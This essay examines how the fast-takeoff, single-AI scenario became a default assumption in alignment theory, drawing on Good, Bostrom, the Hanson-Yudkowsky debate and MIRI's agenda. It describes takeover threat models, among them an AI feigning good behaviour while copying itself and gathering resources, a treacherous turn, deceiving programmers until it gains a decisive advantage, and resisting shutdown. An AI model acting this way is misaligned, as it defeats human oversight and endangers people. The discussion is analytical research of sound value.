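# The fast-takeoff, single-AI scenario as a default assumption in alignment theory

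## What the fast-takeoff, single-AI scenario assumes

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend for them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers a system's aims but not its competence, so an assistant that tries to book the right flight but books the wrong one by mistake is still aligned.

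Alignment theory is the part of alignment research that works with concepts and mathematics, mostly without experiments on real systems. A theorist describes an idealised AI, such as one that always takes the action it expects to serve its goal best, and tries to prove what it would do and how its makers could give it the goal they intended. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, places the shift to this approach in the 2000s, when writers moved from futurist speculation to decision theory (the mathematics of choice) and Bayesianism, which treats beliefs as probabilities that can be revised.

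Most of this work is based on a threat model. In computer security, where the term comes from, a threat model describes who might attack a system and how. In AI safety, it is a stated account of how AI could cause catastrophe, including which systems are involved, who builds and runs them, how they fail, and over what period. Rohin Shah's talk slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divide a threat model into a development model of how people come to build powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI then leads to disaster, and a researcher can have one without the other.

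A researcher can also have a threat model without having chosen it. For example, the question "Which goal should we give a superintelligent agent so that it will still let us switch it off?" presupposes that there will be one such agent, that people will be able to set its goal in advance, and that it will already be superintelligent when they first have to worry about the switch, though nobody who asks the question claims any of this. A default assumption is one that is built into the statement of a problem without argument, whether or not the person working on the problem believes it.

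Default assumptions are common in arguments about powerful AI. In 2025, Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, found four claims in the debate over whether the United States should race China to advanced AI: that an AI could give one state world dominance, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing remains its best option once rivals react. He observed that people usually argue over the last claim and leave the other three as "implicit background assumptions".

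### The scenario as a story

This example of the single-AI scenario uses invented details. A dozen engineers rent a modest number of computers and train a new kind of program. At the start of March it does school algebra badly. They set it to work on its own code, and each version writes a better successor in less time than the last one took. By the end of the month it outperforms every human researcher in every field, and hardly anyone outside the office has heard of it. The nearest competitor is years behind. The engineers believe they gave it the goal of proving useful theorems, but its actual goal is slightly different and requires as many computers as the planet can hold. While its makers can still switch it off, it appears to behave well as it copies itself elsewhere and gathers money and equipment. In April it begins to pursue its actual goal openly. People cannot stop it or make a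 second attempt at setting its goal.

The outline follows Steven Byrnes's summary, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), of scenarios associated above all with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. In Byrnes's account, the jump takes days, weeks or maybe months and very little computing power, in a world much like today's. He calls this scenario by its nickname in the field, "brain in a box in a basement". The final move, which the AI makes openly, also has a counterpart in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 8*, the last phase of Bostrom's takeover story is "overt implementation", in which the AI carries out its plan and perhaps kills the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

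### Five assumptions

The story packs together five assumptions, and a person can hold any of them while dropping others.

- Speed: the takeoff is short.
- Lead: one project is far ahead of all the rest.
- Unity: what that project builds is one agent with one goal.
- One try: after the decisive failure, nobody is in a position to correct it.
- Design: the AI is an optimiser of unspecified construction, and not a trained network whose training is known.

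A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Fast means days to months, and gradual means years or more, though the boundary is a convention. Byrnes quotes a test from Christiano, under which a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the recent doubling time of national economies at roughly 30 years, or a little over 2% a year. Even a gradual takeoff by Christiano's test would therefore include a period of growth about eight times as fast as the recent rate.

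The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better, which then does that research better still. Mateusz dates its start to when AI systems can replace human intelligence as the main driver of AI progress. But recursive self-improvement is only one route to a fast takeoff. In Bostrom's rough formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (recalcitrance). Recursive self-improvement speeds growth by raising the effort. Byrnes instead expects a sharp takeoff because he thinks the difficulty will be low. He guesses that once someone finds the right kind of algorithm, it will take somewhere between 0 and 30 person-years of further research to get from an unimpressive system to superintelligence.

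An AI's lead matters in this scenario because it grows into a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom introduced that term in *Superintelligence* for a lead, in technology and in other respects, big enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". In Byrnes's paraphrase, an AI with such an advantage could crush or co-opt all competition if it chose to, so it could hold the advantage without ever using it.

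If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage uses it, the result may be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not involve an AI. A world government with those powers would qualify, whether democratic or dictatorial, though Bostrom calls it "only one type of singleton among many". The United Nations does not qualify, because its strongest members can defy it. A singleton could also be a moral code that enough people adopt and enforce on one another, so one can arise by agreement, without anyone ever having held a decisive strategic advantage.

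Bostrom also remarks that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a huge variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. So one AI project could be years ahead of all others and still run a million copies of its system that disagree with one another. To describe the superintelligence he expects, Byrnes asks readers to picture an army of a million very fast, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Whether such an army counts as one agent depends on whether its members want the same thing and act together.

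Theorists usually write unity into a problem by giving the AI a utility function. This is a rule U that assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Faced with several actions, an ideal agent works out the expected utility of each one,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

that is, the utility of each outcome o weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes action a, added up over all outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that a delivery robot assigns 10 to a parcel on time, 8 to a late one and 0 to a broken one. The fast road gives a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of breakage, for an expected utility of 9. The slow road makes the parcel late for certain, for an 8. The robot takes the fast road. Set breakage at −20 instead and the fast road drops to 7, so the robot takes the slow one. Everything it does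 follows from the numbers and the probabilities, and whatever the numbers leave out has no weight at all.

Groups often have no utility function. Three people voting by majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of utilities to the three options fits those preferences. Writing "let U be the AI's utility function" therefore assumes that the system being studied acts as one agent with consistent preferences.

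The assumption of one try is known as the "first critical try", the first time an AI could take over if it wanted to, when nobody could correct a failure afterwards. Joe Carlsmith's *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment* (2024) examines what the phrase implies. Any existential catastrophe leaves no one to learn from it, so this feature is not in itself a reason to worry. Sipping from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water could be poisoned, yet people still drink it. People can also learn from failures short of takeover, for instance by catching an AI attempting one. The distinctive claim is that at some point safety begins to depend on what AI systems choose to do, because they have become able to take over.

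Having only one try does not depend on there being a single AI, either. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that could take over by itself from a set of AIs that could take over if they coordinated. AIs could also disempower humanity without coordinating, if they all grabbed for power in the same period. Each case has a first moment when it becomes possible. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for a world in which no single AI can ever take over. He expects coordinated takeover to be harder to prevent, because the most likely way to restrain one powerful AI is with other powerful AIs.

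The remaining assumption concerns the AI's design. The theoretical tradition describes an AI that has a goal and great skill at achieving it, without specifying how anyone made it. Shah shows this gap in a diagram. For the threat model he labels "utility maximizer", he gives a risk model, a planning agent that seeks power, survival and resources, but puts two question marks in place of a development model. His answer on how likely advanced AI is to fit the description is a shrug. He could still list remedies, such as an agent that optimises only mildly or one that learns its goal from human behaviour. For systems that companies actually train, such as language models, the risk model is missing instead. He finds it plausible that these systems lead to advanced AI, but without a risk model he cannot name a remedy.

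If an argument leaves the AI's design unspecified, its result would apply to any machine that fits the description, however people built it. But the result is also hard to connect to a real machine. Members of DeepMind's safety team raised this problem in their *Threat Model Literature Review*, which lists "Lack of development model" among the weaknesses of Carlsmith's much-discussed report on power-seeking AI because the gap makes concrete research questions hard to find. They judged the report by how useful it was for choosing research projects, and they also credited it with having stood the test of time.

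### How the assumptions come apart

People most often confuse the assumptions about speed and lead. Takeoff can be fast or slow with either a large or a small lead, and writers on AI risk have described a scenario for each of the four combinations.

In Byrnes's "brain in a box" scenario, takeoff is fast and there is one leader. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has described a "flash economy" in which takeoff is equally fast but there is no single winner. After a breakthrough, several systems become superintelligent over a few months, just slowly enough for the new abilities to spread among them. They divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid conflict, and each runs an industry. Production booms and people grow dependent on the machines, which eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need but they don't.

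A gradual takeoff can also have one leader, which may be a country. Forethought explores whether a nation could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by outgrowing the rest of the world. The argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets bigger. In the equation Forethought uses, a country that starts twice as large as another is six times as large by the time its own output has grown fivefold. Once trade is included, the country would need to start with more than half of world output. It would also have to work hard to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought calls the piece speculative, and "gradual" fits only loosely because growth ends up extremely fast, though the path there involves no sudden jump and no single AI. RAND, the American research organisation, has a related concept, "decisive economic advantage", for an early lead in AI that reinforces itself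 until it is lasting. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post on that work by the report's author, describes an intelligence explosion (runaway improvement of AI by AI) as only one of several routes to such a lead.

The fourth combination, a gradual takeoff with many leaders, is a multipolar scenario, which *Multipolar Scenarios* (Raemon and Dakara) defines as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The standard example is Christiano's "What failure looks like". The *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises its second part as a scenario in which companies and states come to rely on many AI systems, some of which have learned to seek influence and behave well only while doing so benefits them. During a crisis, one of these systems does something catastrophic, others follow in a cascade, and people cannot recover.

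| | One leader | Several or many leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Brain in a box (Byrnes) | Flash economy (Critch) |
| Gradual takeoff | One country outgrows the world (Forethought) | What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) |

The other three assumptions do not match the rows or columns. Christiano's cascade is gradual and involves many AIs, yet it ends in a failure that nobody can reverse, so there can be only one try even without a fast takeoff, an overwhelming lead or a single unified AI. The country that outgrows the world has an overwhelming lead but is nothing like one optimiser with a single goal. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one or several powerful AIs are more likely, combines the assumptions differently. It assumes that any advanced AI can plan, seeks power, and will improve itself if able, but it leaves open how many such AIs there will be. Those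 assumptions are strong, but they are explicit, so a reader can reject them.

### What a researcher believes and what a problem presupposes

A researcher's forecast is separate from what their research problem assumes. Someone can consistently expect a slow takeoff with dozens of competing companies, all training neural networks, and spend the year on a theorem about one perfect maximiser that gets one chance. The theorem may be a deliberate simplification, like a physicist's frictionless slope, or the researcher may hope that the result carries over to messier worlds. They may also have taken the problem from a reading list without examining its assumptions. Their forecast doesn't show which explanation is right, because it is about the world, while the assumptions are in the problem's wording and mathematics.

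Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance now see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He reports that most of the field places the fast-takeoff, single-AI scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He holds the minority view, so his picture of the majority may be uncharitable. He also finds the majority inconsistent. When asked directly, these researchers agree that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but they answer other questions about the future of AI as if today's methods will continue.

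## How the scenario came to stand behind alignment theory's problems

The single-AI scenario started as a forecast, and its earliest versions lacked several of the five assumptions. In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, follows this remark with one from 1959 by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing. Good added a mechanism, which was that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one.

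Later writers quote the version in Good (1966), a paper they usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

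The passage's proviso about docility already contains the alignment problem, and the word "first" suggests a single machine. But the passage gives no duration for the explosion and does not claim that whoever owns the first machine stays ahead. It also assumes that each improvement will not be much harder to find than the one before.

A few years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had given his view on how many such machines there should be. He imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He thought there should eventually be only one of these machines, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America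 and Russia each built one, he guessed that the two machines would hold a summit conference and connect themselves into one. A single AI was thus a policy goal for him, and he thought the world might start with two. He also remarked that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, and it became the founding concern of the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with Good and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and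 Salamon (2012), also writing from the institute, included the pace when they defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, "fairly rapidly", to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

### The argument over a local explosion

None of this settles whether the explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about that on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff. Hanson argued against what he called a local explosion, in which one AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in the AI's software architecture, and apply it (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion,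 from Age of Em*).

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He asked why people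 who wouldn't believe the UberTool story should believe the same story about a small team's AI.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. Kaj Sotala's summary, printed in the same book, illustrates this with an example in which A improves B by 50%. If B accounts for 5% of A's performance, A becomes 2.5% better, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If B accounts for half, A becomes 25% better, and the process has a much larger chance of continuing. Engelbart's tools saved time on typing and copying, which are a small part of intellectual work, but he could not rewrite the brain that came up with the sentences. An AI that did its own research could work on the thinking itself, which matters most.

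A similar calculation explains why companies rarely pull far ahead of the rest of the world. If a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% rise in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%, because the other 99% still comes from outside at the old rate. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape this limit by doing the outside world's share of the work itself.

Hanson answered that each great transition in history had given its pioneers a smaller advantage than the last. The first multicellular organisms came to dominate life on Earth. When farming spread in Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have accounted for only 20 to 50% of the later population, and the rest came from locals who had copied the techniques in time to survive. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, before it started the Industrial Revolution, and Hanson doubted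 that more than half of the people alive today descend from them. He attributed the trend partly to information leaking more easily and partly to trade tying competitors together. He expected AI to arrive as emulations, which are software copies of human brains, and he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what intelligence is. Hanson compared a mind to a city. He argued that a new city with a better street plan would attract few residents, because most of New York's value lies in what it has accumulated. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a single machine with inputs and outputs, and thought one team could get far ahead on a single technology. He also argued that minds combine badly, since a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together can't match one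 human.

Yudkowsky also had an argument for assuming a single AI. He argued that two AIs that see the same apple will each form their own concept of it and will, in effect, think in different languages. An AI would therefore find it easier to rewrite its own code than to sell the change to an AI with a different design. Improvements would stay within the system that made them, so one coherent system would take off.

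Yudkowsky predicted only loosely and qualitatively that an AI would become powerful quickly in human terms, and he declined to say how quickly. He agreed with Hanson that factors such as the number of competitors, leaks and shared standards could widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, but he weighted them differently. In 2008, then, the AI's lead and its unity were claims that an opponent could dispute.

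The two pictures also lead to different research. If growth is local, the future depends on one system's goals, and the natural questions are how to specify those goals and ensure the system keeps them as it rewrites itself. If growth spreads through the economy, many systems share power, and Hanson's advice to anyone who fears a single dominant competitor is to promote whatever narrows the gap between competitors. MIRI's researchers shared Yudkowsky's view that growth would be local and worked on the questions that follow from it.

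### One owl

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought those questions to a much larger audience in 2014. He distinguished takeoffs lasting minutes to days, months or years, and decades or centuries, and thought one of the two faster kinds was more likely than the slowest. He also thought an intelligence explosion would encourage a winner-take-all dynamic, partly because competitors may be separated by more time than the takeoff lasts. Countries developed nuclear weapons and rockets years or decades apart. If the runner-up in AI is even one year behind and the takeoff lasts a few weeks, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins.

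Bostrom hedged his argument for a single winner, but only one of his book's fifteen chapters covers multipolar scenarios. Most of the others concern what a single superintelligence would do and how its makers could control it or choose its goals. The opening fable also has just one owl, and its sparrows have no smaller bird to practise on. Some of them decide that an owl would be a great help and set out to find an egg, while one sparrow wants to learn how to tame an owl first.

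In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that the book's argument assumed a discontinuity, in which superintelligence would probably emerge through a jump in one system's abilities rather than through gradual progress, and that three conclusions depended on that jump.

A decisive strategic advantage depends on a sudden jump in AI abilities because the winning AI must be far stronger than every other AI, and gradual progress would tend to produce rivals close behind. The claim that people cannot solve alignment by trial and error also depends on a jump, which would skip the intermediate systems they could have learned from. The treacherous turn needs a jump too. Bostrom uses this term for the point when an AI that behaved well only because it was weak becomes strong enough to act on its real goals, and does so without warning. One commenter on Adamczewski's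 work argued that if abilities rise gradually, there should be a period in which less capable AIs fail to hide their goals, or try to deceive people and get caught, whereas a jump would skip that period.

Adamczewski then described later arguments that don't depend on the jump. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace still saw misalignment as the source of danger but allowed for gradual progress. In their version, people deploy misaligned AIs throughout the economy, and human values slowly lose their influence. The commenter noticed that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the strongest AI and the next strongest, whereas Christiano and Grace need only a gap between AIs and humans. Other writers worried instead about malicious use, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed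 than Bostrom's, and that those about misuse, war and competition rarely involved existential harm.

The same commenter was not convinced that noticing misalignment in weak systems would let people correct it in the gradual version. Early misalignment might be obvious and still hard to fix, and a system that is "aligned enough" at its present level would be useful enough to keep. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, with bitter disagreement after each one and some countries speeding up while others impose bans. He was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, and less sure the faster it went. On this view, the arguments for a treacherous turn and against relying on trial and error are weaker without a sudden jump in capability, but people may still not make good use of the trials.

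### What the 2014 agenda takes from the scenario

A few months after *Superintelligence* appeared, MIRI published a research agenda that turned these worries into problems a mathematician could work on. The agenda, titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* since 2016 (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), covers six topics. Within them it sets out fourteen short technical problems in italics, each of which a reader can take up separately.

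The scenario is easiest to see in the paper's reasons for choosing its topics. The topics are meant to be ones that nobody can outsource to "forerunners of the target AI system", a phrase that refers to a single system. A footnote cites Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's view that it is especially likely if an agent can acquire hardware or improve its own software. The paper warns of a treacherous turn, in which an AI trained by punishment might deceive and placate its programmers "until it found a way to gain a decisive advantage". It also says that total control over a superintelligent system would put unprecedented power into a few people's hands. It refers readers to seven numbered chapters of *Superintelligence*, but not to the chapter on multipolar scenarios.

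MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* preserves the December 2014 opening, which asks how to ensure that an agent will help its programmers improve it, "given that mistakes in the initial version are inevitable". The later text refers instead to mistakes "in early AI systems". "Initial version" suggests one machine that is revised over time, while "early AI systems" could include the work of several projects over several years. MIRI's announcement does not explain the change, and the question in the later text still concerns "this agent".

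The fourteen problems themselves are much barer. None of them mentions a takeoff, a rival project or a first system. What the six topics borrow from the scenario varies a good deal:

| Topic | The question in brief | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent that is part of the world learn about it and find its goals there? | One agent; nothing about speed or rivals |
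| Decision theory | What is the best action when others can predict or copy the agent? | Nothing; the main example has two agents |
| Logical uncertainty | How should a reasoner with limited time assign probabilities to mathematical claims? | Nothing |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | An AI that makes its successors with little outside checking |
| Error tolerance | How can an agent be built to accept correction? | An agent with goals and the power to resist |
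| Value specification | How can a system learn what its operators want? | Operators who can set the goals of a powerful agent |

Logical uncertainty is the clearest case of an alignment problem that would exist no matter how many companies built advanced AI or how long they took. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner might have the machine's full plans and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, since it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

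The decision theory section even starts with more than one agent. A program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Neither copy can physically affect the other, so standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal. Yet the copies must choose alike, so each would do better by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that handles such cases, and they point to work in which programs that can read each other's source code cooperate without being exploitable. Such a theory would be at least as necessary in a world with many AI systems as in a world with one.

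Vingean reflection, named after Vinge, is the problem closest to the old scenario. Soares and Fallenstein think it likely that people will build a generally intelligent system which then creates a superintelligence or turns itself into one. The result, they write, depends "entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning about its self-modifications". Only a system as smart as the successor could predict everything it will do, so the original system has to check its successor by reasoning about it in general terms.

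A parent that demands proof also cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same formal system. To argue that the successor's reasoning is sound because it is similar to its own, the parent would first have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently strong and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the parent cannot complete this proof.

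The obstacle is a fact about logic, so the speed of takeoff does not affect it. Another commenter on Adamczewski made this point against his division of the arguments into early and late, writing that the worry about self-trust under self-modification "has nothing to do with sudden growth". Only the word "entirely" depends on the scenario. If companies release a new model every few months and people test each one before they rely on it, the outcome also depends on the testers, and a parent's inability to verify its successor matters less.

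The section on error tolerance has a similar structure. Soares and Fallenstein observe that people correct today's systems by switching them off and editing the code, but that a superintelligence could acquire hardware and create subagents, making it doubtful that its programmers could control it. The technical question is how to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without making it want to cause or prevent the press. A moderately capable AI in ordinary use at a single company could pose the same problem. The scenario affects only how serious the consequences would be if the problem weren't solved.

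Of the five assumptions, the problems keep unity, leave the design unspecified, and almost entirely drop speed and lead. The assumption of one try survives in the case for doing theory early. Soares and Fallenstein argued that the stakes are too high to rely on testing and that people need a formal understanding of why a system will behave well. They used chess as their example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player in terms of trees of possible moves, and they thought it would be hard to trust a practical chess program without those concepts. They conceded that application has come before theory in many fields, but argued that in safety-critical work certain insights have to come first.

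The argument for working on alignment theory early is stronger if one system will jump past human control than if a long series of systems gives people time to learn. A theorem may therefore hold in every scenario, even though the reason for spending years on it applies mainly in the first. Soares and Fallenstein had no working designs to study, so they chose questions that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would raise, and they openly accepted the risk that early work might turn out to be irrelevant.

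### How newcomers take the assumption on

A student who starts on one of the fourteen problems gets the question without the argument for its importance. The shutdown button problem, for example, is posed as a question about a utility function. The student can work on it for a year without asking who else has an AI, because the mathematics can be done without knowing.

The omission is easier to miss because of the notation. The expected utility formula has no separate symbol for another AI, whose actions are included in P, the probability of each outcome. A theorist can therefore truthfully say that the model allows for other agents without ever thinking about one. Suppose the delivery robot has its first set of numbers (10 for on time, 8 for late, 0 for broken), but a competitor's robots now crowd the fast road, so that the chance of arriving on time drops from 90% to 60% and the chance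 of breakage rises to 40%. The fast road is now worth 6, so the robot takes the slow one. This calculation is correct, but it treats the competitor as a fixed condition of the road. If the competitor watches our robot and changes roads in response, the probabilities depend on a contest that the formula leaves out.

Other routes into the field could pass on the same habit. Readers who start with *Superintelligence* encounter the scenario of a single dominant AI before any alternative. Prize judges need a problem whose solutions they can grade, which is easier when the problem involves one agent with one utility function than when it involves an economy of agents. Students who join a mentor's project usually accept the problem as the mentor has framed it. These mechanisms are plausible, but finding out how much each one matters would take interviews or surveys of new researchers.

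Published claims about the field's framing are often stated more firmly than their evidence supports. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) write that most alignment research is about ensuring that one superintelligent system pursues goals compatible with human ones, and they cite the MIRI agenda as an example. They support this claim with references rather than a count of studies. Some of the references have more modest aims, such as training a language model to follow instructions. Such papers study one system at a time, as most experiments do, without necessarily assuming that one system will rule the world.

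More usefully, they find that people outside safety research also describe AGI (artificial general intelligence) in the singular, in forecasts of when "the" first AGI will arrive and in company plans that lead up to one. A newcomer could pick up the assumption from this wording before reading any alignment papers.

Researchers' motives are also hard to determine. Adamczewski found it unclear which argument for working on AI risk motivates the people who work on it, and he urged them to make this clear, because the answer affects which safety work matters most. One person replied that he was motivated most by the belief that AI will have a large impact and that it is worth trying to make that impact good. Another thought that many people who work from the discontinuity argument consider a jump less than 50% likely, perhaps very unlikely, but prepare for it because so much is at stake. Those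 people have chosen the scenario knowingly, but their theorems look the same as those of someone who never noticed the assumption.

### A newer default

*Foom & Doom 1* reports that most alignment researchers now dismiss the scenario of one fast-growing AI, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the field still quietly believes in it. Byrnes's separate figure of "probably" more than 95% is for people who expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. It includes many who grant that AI methods might change first, so it reflects how people talk and plan as much as what they would say on a questionnaire.

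Another insider's impression is milder. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the intelligence explosion "probably the single most controversial premise" among people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI, a group in which the reviewer includes herself. This implies that a fair number of them still defend the premise. Neither writer ran a survey, and they may have had different colleagues in mind.

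They were also describing different beliefs. Someone can expect language models to lead to superintelligence and also expect a fast takeoff with one winner, if the models take over AI research inside the leading company. Byrnes mentions one such forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reaching superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research. AI systems running in parallel could do that work in a short time. A survey that tested his figure would need separate questions about what methods will produce superintelligence, how long the takeoff will last, and how far ahead the leader will be.

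Byrnes's complaint that these researchers are inconsistent still stands despite the doubts about the number. If he is right, the idea that today's methods will continue has become a default assumption in the same sense as the old one. This assumption also has practical consequences. For example, a plan to keep superintelligence safe by having governments watch the largest data centres works only if nobody can build superintelligence without such data centres, and people can discuss the plan at length without stating that premise.

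The newer default reverses two of the old assumptions for the researchers Byrnes has in mind: they now assume that people know how the AI is built and that its abilities grow gradually. The assumption of a single AI seems to have survived. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that the standard benchmarks, from multiple-choice tests across 57 subjects to public leaderboards, score one model at a time. A researcher who gives up the ideal maximiser to test language models may well still be studying a single system.

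## The case for planning around one fast-growing AI

Defenders of the single-AI scenario make two independent claims. They forecast that a fast takeoff with a single winner is likely, and they argue that theorists should prepare for that scenario even if it is unlikely, because mistakes would do the most damage there and preparation has to start earliest. Someone who puts the odds at one in ten can still accept the second claim, and someone who accepts the forecast can reject the second claim because they think theory is hopeless and governments should stop the technology.

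### Two ways for growth to be fast

The forecast starts from Bostrom's relation between effort and difficulty. With I for a system's intelligence, O for optimisation power (the effort) and R for recalcitrance (the difficulty), it reads

dI/dt = O / R,

where dI/dt is the speed at which I grows. To see how this behaves, take a system that starts at I = 1, with invented units. If human researchers supply one unit of effort a year and R stays at 1, intelligence rises in a straight line by one unit a year. Now let the system do the research itself, so that O equals I. Growth becomes exponential, and intelligence doubles about every eight months. If each gain also makes the next one easier, so that R shrinks as 1/I, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which passes every finite level before the first year is over. But if difficulty rises in step with intelligence, so that R equals I, the two cancel.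 The system then gains one unit a year again, even though it does all its own research.

A fast takeoff needs either large optimization power (O) or small recalcitrance (R), so self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee one. Because nobody has a scale that measures intelligence in units, the relation can help people identify where they disagree, but they can't use it to predict when a takeoff will happen.

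Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff relies on a large O. As Byrnes summarises Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, human brains are comically inefficient and human institutions are worse, so AI will be far better than people at AI research and will improve itself rapidly. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem*, which Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed, gives more detailed reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, while giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. According to MIRI, a superintelligence could at least do the work of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, so that each does about two centuries of thinking a week.

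MIRI concedes that such a nation wouldn't develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. A car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. But MIRI argues that fast thinkers would run fewer tests and plan each one carefully, as the designers of space probes do. Experiments are part of R in the relation, and the forecast depends on how far clever planning can lower R. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research bear directly on this route.

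Go is MIRI's main example of AI passing quickly through human level. Within a year, programs went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who expects a slower takeoff, replied to a similar argument from Byrnes that programs took many years to get through the whole human range in chess and Go. These statements can both be true because professionals occupy only the top of that range. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled player (about two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computation, an increase he called very small in some ways and not that small in others. A company could make that increase quickly only if it already owned the chips and didn't have to wait for them to be manufactured.

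### A method nobody is watching

Byrnes relies on a small R. He doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, but he thinks a different method, similar to how the human brain learns, will. His evidence that such a method exists is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across a hundred million units. The genome that specifies it is fairly small. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and computers with a single brain design. A person controlling an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, without anyone doing research to adapt their brain. Byrnes expects one AI design to pick up new work in the same way.

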